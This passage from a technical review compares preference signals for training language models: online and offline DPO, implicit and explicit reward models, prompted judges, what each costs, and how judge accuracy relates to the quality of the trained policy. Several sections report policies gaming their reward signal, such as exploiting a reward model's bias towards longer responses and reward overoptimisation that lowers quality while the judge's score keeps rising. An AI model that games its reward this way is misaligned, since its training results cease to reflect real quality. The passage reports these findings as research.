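Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, so the age of the responses mattered more than the choice between these algorithms. The responses don't have to come from the latest policy. On mathematics, updating the policy that writes them only every 100 steps gave 58.9, though the same interval made training on user requests unstable. Part of the gain on user requests may be false, since responses grew longer during training and the researchers suspect the policies were exploiting the reward model's bias towards longer responses. This can't explain the gain on mathematics.

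One theoretical reason for the gap is data coverage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that offline methods need data covering everything any policy might generate, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best policy generates.

Fresh responses help only if the labeller judges them well. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B for Danish, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's biases. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model and one language and doesn't test the feedback loop separately.

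### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

A DPO-trained policy can label new preference pairs, because its implicit reward can score any response. Whether to use it this way depends on how well that reward generalises.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models on chat and summarisation data. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Labels from the explicit model also improved a small policy more. The policy scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO, and two further rounds raised this to 13.9 with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1 with the implicit reward's.

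A larger study gives a less one-sided result. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. These are the average accuracies after training on UltraFeedback:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
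| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of each token. Making the words of a chosen response more probable can lower the probability of its paraphrases, and making a rejected response less probable can raise the probability of its paraphrases.

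One test used hand-written responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both kinds of model learned to prefer agreement and ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had shifted their preferences between the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

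Another common explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy is that DPO has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses this difference in difficulty to explain why fitting a reward model first can lead to a better policy. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't explain the lower accuracy. They trained a small model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the policy couldn't write a single valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, and a tiny probability can grow many times over and still be too small for the policy to produce that response.

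Overfitting may also contribute. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trained both kinds of model on random labels, which contain no pattern to learn. DPO's training loss fell close to zero while its loss on new pairs rose. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level expected from guessing. This fits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' view that a separate reward model restrains the policy because it does not fit every verdict.

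Recent results for finished models support the same conclusion. On *RMGAP* (2026), a test of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO policy was correct on 55.4% of pairs, compared with 68.0% for an explicit reward model of the same size. The two models were trained on different data, so the method may account for only part of the difference.

Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit reward did ten points better on mathematics and code, and neither dependence on wording nor overfitting accounts for it. The advantage didn't reappear when they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, where both kinds of model performed close to chance.

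## What each approach costs

A preference signal has three costs. Raters or a model label comparisons beforehand, the developer trains a signal model on those labels, and the signal model then evaluates the policy's responses throughout training. Each source incurs them differently:

| Source | Labels beforehand | Training the signal model | Evaluating the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Only enough to check the judge | None | A general model reads instructions and often writes reasoning |
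| Bradley-Terry reward model | Thousands of comparisons or more | Yes | One run per response, nothing written |
| Direct preference model | Thousands of comparisons or more | Yes | One run per pair, from one written letter to a full analysis |

Offline DPO pays only for labels, because nothing evaluates the policy's responses during training.

Evaluation can easily become the largest of the three. In the RRC experiments, Wang and colleagues trained their signal models on 40,500 comparisons, then trained policies on 7,500 prompts with eight responses each. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt takes 210,000 comparisons per pass, about five times the number used to train the signal models.

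### Counting evaluations

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to one prompt for a GRPO update. A reward model runs 16 times, once per response. Comparing all pairs takes $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to counter position bias. Comparing each response with two fixed anchors takes 32 comparisons, or 64 in both orders. A rubric judge runs 16 times if it marks all the criteria in one call, or 160 times if it marks ten criteria separately.

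Wang and colleagues give the number of comparisons for all pairs of $m$ responses as $m(m-1)/2$, which grows with the square of $m$, although they describe it as growing in proportion to $m \log m$. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 responses raises the count from 120 to 496, while two anchors require only 64. In a group of 16, anchors save comparisons only if there are seven or fewer.

Tournaments also reduce the number of comparisons. The seeded knockout described earlier would need 30 for 16 responses. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results of a tournament format borrowed from chess, in which responses with similar records are compared over a fixed number of rounds and none is eliminated. This format takes 20 comparisons for eight responses, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and at most 48 for 16. The General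 Preference Model needs only 16 runs for 16 responses, as a reward model does.

### From evaluations to money

The price of an evaluation depends on how much text the model reads and writes. A reward model writes nothing, while a prompted judge writes one token for a verdict alone and hundreds or more if it also writes out its reasoning. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. OpenAI's *Pricing* gives the same rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model.

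The estimates below assume 500 tokens of instructions and user prompt and 500 tokens per response, so the judge reads 1,000 tokens to mark one response and 1,500 to compare two. They show the cost in dollars of judging one group of 16 responses with Opus 5.5:

| Method | Evaluations | Verdicts only | 300 tokens written per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, ten criteria in one call | 16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
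| Two anchors | 32 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Two anchors, both orders | 64 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Rubric, ten criteria separately | 160 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| All pairs | 120 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

Judging 10,000 groups costs between about 700 dollars for rubric verdicts in one call and 28,800 dollars for all pairs in both orders with reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much, or between 17 and 720 dollars.

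When a prompted judge gives only a verdict, almost all the cost comes from input tokens. Asking for 300 tokens of reasoning doubles the price of a comparison, and longer reasoning soon accounts for most of it. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per comparison, judging every pair of responses in both orders would cost $11 per group.

Caching can reduce the cost of input text, because ten calls about the same response share most of their text. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price for input that Opus 5.5 has recently processed.

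A reward model or direct preference model that a developer trains and runs on its own hardware has no comparable published price. The reward model processes the least text because it needs no instructions and scores each response once. A direct preference model that compares all pairs processes each of the 16 responses 15 times.

### The price of labels

Labels collected before training cost half as much, because Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait. A training run that needs rewards before its next update can't use this discount. At the discounted rate, Opus 5.5 could judge 100,000 pairs in both orders, with 300 tokens of reasoning each time, for about 1,200 dollars, and Haiku 5.5 could do the same for 30 dollars.

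Prices for human labels are harder to find. Dong and colleagues called human feedback "extremely expensive" in 2024 but gave no figure. Lambert estimated 500,000 dollars for a typical contract but gave no price per comparison. Even if that sum bought a million comparisons, each would cost 50 cents, about 40 times as much as a label from Opus 5.5 in the example above. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that human labels cost a little over ten times as much as model labels, so the gap has probably widened. These estimates don't account for any difference in quality between human and model labels.

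### Calls and hours

The number of calls is a poor guide to how long training takes. Wang and colleagues timed their runs with 8-billion-parameter signal models and groups of eight responses:

| Source of the reward | Evaluations per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 8 | 8.2 hours |
| Generative model, probability of beating one reference | 8 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 hours |
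| Wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours |

Making eight times as many comparisons added at most two hours, because eight copies of the signal model worked in parallel while the policy was training. The anchor runs made more than twice as many comparisons as the all-pairs runs and still finished sooner. The anchors were generated in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the signal model still made every comparison during training.

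Judging can also be a small part of a run when the responses take a lot of compute to generate. Wu and colleagues trained coding agents that take up to 40 steps to fix a bug and used the policy itself to compare failed attempts. The comparisons lengthened training by about 20%. Each run lasted six to eight days on at least 64 GPUs, so they added about a day or more.

### A judge that doesn't write

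A trained judge can score responses against a written rubric without generating written verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and leaves its parameters unchanged. The model reads the prompt, the response and one criterion. A simple classifier, called a probe, then takes the model's hidden state at the last token and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion.

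To train the probe, they had GPT-4o label 500 responses. This produced 3,766 verdicts on individual criteria for about 2.43 dollars, or a fifteenth of a cent each. They then trained the same policy on science questions with the probe and, separately, with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a yes or no for each criterion. Both judges marked every criterion separately:

| | Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | Written verdicts, 8 billion parameters |
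|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 8,390 seconds | 89,912 seconds |
| Length of the whole run | 8 hours 52 minutes | 11 hours 12 minutes |
| Policy's final score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The probe used about a tenth of the judging time, partly because its model is smaller. The whole run was only 21% shorter, because judging calls ran in parallel and the run still included generating responses and training the policy on them.

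The probe's policy scored higher, but the evidence that it is better is weak. Each judge had only one run, the test had only 100 questions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662). GPT-4o also graded the final policies, which favours a probe trained to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind test, people preferred the probe's policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and preferred the untrained one on 6, but nobody compared the two trained policies this way.

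The 8-billion-parameter judge was also a weak baseline. On a separate set of responses, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.609 macro-F1, compared with 0.835 for the small model's probe. The result therefore shows that a small model's probe can replace a mediocre judge, but leaves open whether it can replace a frontier model.

Using more compute for a larger probe didn't produce a better policy. Probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.588 and 0.506. In a small sample of groups, the largest probe gave nearly the same reward to every response, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

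A probe may also need new labels when the task changes. One trained on science labels reached 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical labels. At these prices, relabelling costs a few dollars.

### Choosing the less accurate model

Dong and colleagues' direct preference model picked the better response in 94.7% of reasoning pairs, compared with 86.4% for their Bradley-Terry model. However, they ranked responses for DPO with the Bradley-Terry model, which needs fewer evaluations.

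They gave three reasons for using the Bradley-Terry model. A length penalty is easy to subtract from a score. The number of evaluations is proportional to the number of responses, whereas ranking by comparisons is more complicated. They also thought the model might be good enough, since it fell clearly behind only on reasoning.

Choosing DPO pairs by pairwise comparison would have taken less computation than the number of possible pairs suggests. Each round used 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each, so the reward model made 320,000 evaluations. Comparing every pair would have taken 2.4 million comparisons, but DPO needed only the best and worst response to each prompt, and 22 comparisons are enough to find them if the verdicts are consistent. Eight comparisons split the responses into winners and losers, seven more find the best winner, and another seven find the worst loser. That comes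 to 440,000 comparisons per round, or 880,000 if each pair is judged in both orders. For reasoning prompts, the extra accuracy of pairwise comparison might well have justified the extra computation.

### Costs that return during training

A budget for only one round of labels is likely to be too small, because training moves the policy away from the responses that raters judged. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the trained policy gave its own responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. Anthropic and Meta therefore collected new comparisons as their policies changed. Each round costs about as much as the last, but Gao and colleagues estimate that later rounds improve the policy less.

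A prompted judge avoids this, but someone still has to check its labels against human judgments. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by marking 600 criteria across 100 responses themselves. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. Developers most need a judge for these qualities, since a program can check many of the hard requirements.

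Checking a judge against a small sample of human verdicts can miss differences that matter. If the judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 independent verdicts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. That is nearly as large as the gap between Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges in medicine, a gap that had a large effect on training. Halving the margin takes four times as many human verdicts.

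The check also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues compared their judge with another model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 new pairs every ten training steps, and agreement was somewhat lower later in training. Checking a 400-step run at that rate takes 8,000 verdicts. A model can supply them cheaply, but agreement between two models can't reveal a bias they share. Having people judge the pairs instead would bring back much of the cost that the prompted judge was meant to avoid.

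## How the three compare in experiments

A developer can compare preference signals by counting how often each one matches verdicts it wasn't trained on, or by training policies on the signals and seeing which policy is better. The first method takes far less compute because it needs no policy training, but the two methods can rank the signals in opposite orders.

### One small model used in three ways

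In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared all three sources using the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Besides training the reward model and the direct preference model described earlier, they prompted Llama 3 itself to judge, without further training. The table shows how often each picked the better response on the four parts of RewardBench, in percent:

| Source | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
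|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Direct preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Chat Hard consists of subtle pairs in which the worse response can look better at first. The prompted judge did worse than chance on it. Both trained models beat the prompted judge on every part, and they differed clearly from each other only on reasoning.

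The base model and the data can matter more than the method. UltraRM-13B, an older Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 2 and trained on fewer datasets, scored 55.0% on safety and 62.4% on reasoning. Both scores are below the prompted Llama 3's, and the reasoning score is 24 points below the newer reward model's. So a model trained on comparisons isn't always a better judge than a prompted one.

This experiment is a weak test of prompting today. Using one model for all three sources isolates the effect of training, but it also removes prompting's main advantage, that a developer can prompt a far larger model than they could afford to train. A prompted judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. When Mahan and colleagues prompted a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, its RewardBench accuracy was 60.6% without reasoning before answering and 75.2% with it.

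### Frontier judges against trained models

RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025, usually asks for the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested prompted judges, reward models and generative reward models on it and on six other sets of preferences. These are some of the results, in percent:

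| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| o3 | Prompted judge | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 77.1 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters) | Reward model | 79.1 | 68.7 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | Reward model | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' model (7 billion) | Generative reward model | 57.6 | 63.4 |
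| Wang and colleagues' model (32 billion) | Generative reward model | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The best prompted judges now match or beat the trained models, which reverses the 2024 result. All four prompted judges date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. But Skywork-Reward, a small reward model with 8 billion parameters, remains competitive on some tasks and beat two of the four prompted judges on RewardBench 2.

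The ranking also depends on the test. On one test of writing preferences, three reward models with 8 billion parameters scored between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing, while the four prompted judges scored between 59% and 64%. The small reward models look much better on RewardBench 2.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models do better than generative models at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but that generative models improve more with size. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 68.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter one averaged 71.8%. RM-R1, an earlier generative model, rose from 57.6% at 7 billion parameters to 70.4% at 32 billion.

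Much of that gain probably comes from the underlying language models rather than from how they learned to judge. The two models that Wang and colleagues started from scored 52.1% and 66.7% when prompted before any preference training, a gap of nearly 15 points. The small and large reward models also came from different developers, who used different data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a developer who can run only a small model should consider a reward model first.

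Whether trained reward models or trained generative models score higher can depend on the benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) collects results in which the best reward model scored 93.8% on RewardBench and the best generative model 87.2%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore differences in style, the best generative model scored 75.7% and the best reward model 68.3%. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces another trained generative model, which scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. The prompted judges in both studies are models from 2024, so beating them is weak evidence about how a current model would compare when prompted.

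### Familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Held-out verdicts often come from the same dataset as the training verdicts, which favours trained models over prompted judges. Mahan and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B throughout, also tested their models on other datasets. After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley-Terry model did about as well as the best direct preference models on new labels from that dataset.

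None of the models had trained on RewardBench. On this benchmark, the direct preference model that reasoned before answering, trained with DPO on its own analyses, scored 81.9%. The direct preference model that answered without reasoning scored 78.9%, and the untrained judge scored 77.8%. The Bradley-Terry model scored lower than both trained direct models. Reasoning helped most on safety.

The differences were much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. On new UltraInteract pairs, the Bradley-Terry model was correct about 94% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the direct preference model that reasoned first and 68.8% for the prompted judge. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model fell below 50%, while the prompted judge scored 76.6% and the direct preference model that reasoned first scored 87.2%. The direct preference model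 that answered at once scored 70.8%, so comparing the responses directly wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

A score below chance suggests that the reward model had learned a cue that marked the winner in UltraInteract but the loser in RewardBench. On the other parts of RewardBench, the prompted judge scored highest, at 78.0%, compared with 75.0% for the reasoning model. A developer with many comparisons from the target task has good reason to train a judge, but a prompted judge is safer when the task may change.

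Accuracy, even on a new benchmark, doesn't measure how well a judge performs as the policy changes during training, so the only real test is to train a policy with that judge.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Experiments that train policies usually compare only two of the three sources. Lee and colleagues got better summaries by training on a prompted judge's scores than by training on scores from a reward model fitted to the judge's labels. In the RRC experiments, training with a generative model produced a better policy than training with a Bradley-Terry model, especially when the reward came from counting wins. Neither project trained policies on all three sources.

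*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* instead compares different kinds of judges that read two responses together, using creative writing as the task. The researchers took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs as the reference evaluator, and it matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

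The reference then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges answered at once and learned by next-token prediction. Others reasoned first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the reference's verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference on held-out stories more often than the others did. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 83.2% agreement, up from 60.0% before training.

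Next, they trained policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and they dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. The reference evaluator compared versions of the policies from throughout training. They then used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

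The table compares the highest rating each policy reached. A positive lead means that the judge that answered at once trained the better policy. The last column converts the lead into the share of comparisons that policy would win:

| Policy size (billions of parameters) | Judge size | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | -35 | -134 to 49 | 45% |
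| 1.7 | 4 | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | +41 | -32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | +41 | -67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The less accurate judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Five of the leads are clearly above zero. The intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons. Each judge had one training run per setting, so repeating the runs could change some of the results. Averaging each run's five best versions instead of using only the best one gives the same seven wins.

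### Late declines and training beyond the useful point

Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, ending an average of 130 points below them across the eight settings, compared with 60 for the others. Larger policies peaked sooner under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. A more capable policy may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

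The researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter policies with judges that they had only prompted. In a separate set of ratings, the policies reached these peaks:

| Judge | Trained on preferences | Only prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 961 | 476 |
| Reasons first | 803 | 542 |

Training the judge helped both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped the prompted judges but hurt the trained ones. However, the score of the policy with the trained reasoning judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460 while that judge's rating of it kept rising, a familiar pattern of reward overoptimisation. At step 460, the policy with the prompted reasoning judge was ahead at 542, but it had been well behind only ten steps earlier, so the exact crossover point means little.

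More training can make a judge more accurate but worse for training policies. In one experiment, researchers saved a reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that developers should choose between saved judges by doing a short policy training run with each when practical.

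Making the judge larger helped more reliably than making it reason. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges that answered without reasoning first produced better policies as they grew, up to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning judges improved up to 8 billion parameters but did slightly worse at 14 billion.

### How far to trust the reversal

The main weakness is the reference evaluator. It answers immediately, belongs to the same Qwen3 family as all the judges, and was trained on human-written stories rather than the policies' outputs. As the policies changed, the reference and the judges that answered immediately may have made similar mistakes. Policies trained with those judges would then have received higher ratings without being better.

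A small check with a second evaluator gives some reason for concern. The researchers had Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family, compare the best stories from both kinds of policy. The policy whose judge answered at once won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 (63%) with 14-billion ones. The reference's ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82%. Even allowing for the small samples, the advantage was much smaller under the second evaluator, or absent. That evaluator used different written criteria, which may explain part of the gap.

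The stories also became repetitive despite their high ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best version trained with answers at once began with the same line. Raters reading one story at a time might not mind, but regular users would soon notice.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one with next-token prediction and the other with GRPO, so the results don't show that reasoning itself does harm. In RRC, probabilities from the same generative model led to similar policies whether or not it reasoned. The results give stronger support to the conclusion that higher accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. The researchers cite three earlier studies that found the same, including *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations to predict training results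 with less compute.

### A higher score and worse labels

Melikidze and colleagues found a similar reversal between a reward model and a prompted judge. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, while their prompted judge, Qwen3-235B, scored 74.4%. The reward model was ahead on four of the six parts, including mathematics and safety. But in early experiments, policies trained on labels from its scores were significantly worse, so the researchers used the prompted judge.

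They give no figures for those experiments, so the result is a useful warning but weak evidence. It is especially surprising because they chose RewardBench 2 partly for its high correlation with training results. A benchmark that predicts results well across many models can still be wrong about two particular ones.

Their main experiments show that label accuracy is only part of what makes preference data useful. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and the same judge marked the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then tried different ways of choosing the two answers for DPO. In one method, they didn't consult the judge at all and always treated the answer from Qwen3-32B as better than the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The last two columns show gains in percentage points for a policy, averaged over four benchmarks, and for a reward model trained on the same pairs:

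| How the pair was chosen | Average mark, chosen | Average mark, rejected | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The policy learned very little from pairs of excellent answers, even though the chosen answers scored higher than those in the random pairs. Pairs with a large difference in quality gave a clearer signal. Training on the unjudged pairs produced the best policy in the table but by far the worst reward model, perhaps because the answers always came from the same two models and so had little variety.

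The unjudged pairs had an advantage only with DPO. With IPO, they gave a gain of 9.8 points, compared with 15.1 for pairs of the best and worst answers. Much of the DPO gain also came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Even so, with the same judge, choosing pairs differently changed the policy's gain several-fold.

### Why accuracy and usefulness come apart

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes don't all affect a policy equally. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows this for DPO. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one. With the correct label, the loss is $\ell_+ = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$. With the wrong label, it is $\ell_- = -\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$. Because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the gradients differ by

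$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

The right-hand side depends on the pair. A wrong label does little damage if the two stories are nearly identical, because changing the policy's parameters moves their probabilities almost equally. It does more damage if they differ a lot. Mistakes also add up if they push the policy in the same direction, as a judge's biases do.

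For example, suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. In 30 of the pairs, only one story ends with a moral, and that story is always the worse one. The first judge's mistakes are spread evenly across all the pairs, so it prefers the story with the moral in 6 of the 30. The second judge makes all its mistakes on these 30 pairs, so it prefers the story with the moral in 20 of them. Both judges are 80% accurate, but training on the first judge's preferences teaches the policy to drop morals, while training on the second's teaches it to add them.

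The judge also affects which pairs the policy trains on, because software drops pairs that get contradictory verdicts from the judge. The researchers offer these as possible reasons for their result but didn't measure how much each contributed.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and that reason may not help it judge new responses. Wang and colleagues compared judges' written critiques with those of human raters. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique missed or misstated the human's main points 26% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, the figure was 44%. Some of these critiques may have been sound but different from the human's. Such cases were far less common in mathematics, because a numerical answer is hard to guess, while a guess between two responses is right half the time.

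Rewarding a generative model only for correct verdicts can make it worse at judging individual criteria. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a model compare responses on separate criteria before giving an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised its overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Adding rewards for sound judgments on each criterion, along with guidance on which criteria to use, raised overall accuracy to 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8%.

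Improving a judge's reasons seems to help training more than the small gain in accuracy suggests. Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone and another with an added reward for making the same main points as human raters. The first judge averaged 61.6% accuracy on the seven tests and the second 63.4%. They then used each judge to train a policy, using a tournament to convert the judge's comparisons into scores. When four language models compared the two policies, the one trained with the second judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter.

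The difference was larger when the judges picked the best of eight computer programs. The untrained policy solved 77.1% of the problems in a coding test. Using the second judge to select programs raised this to 86.0%, while using the first lowered it to 75.0%. The more accurate judge was also more useful here, so accuracy and usefulness don't always conflict. But it would have been hard to predict how differently the judges would perform in use from their average accuracy, which differed by less than two points.

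### What developers use

The published recipes for open models draw on more than one of these sources, though they may not match what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do with their latest models. Melikidze and colleagues name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 as models trained on data in which a language model had scored or ranked several responses to each prompt. Meta instead used separate reward models for Llama 3, in a method that Mahan and colleagues describe as a hybrid of online DPO and reward models.

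Some newer projects do part of this work without a judge. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used pairs in which a larger model from one family wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected response. This method is inexpensive, but it works only where the larger model is reliably better. Developers also can't use it to determine which of two responses from the same policy is better, as GRPO and online DPO require.
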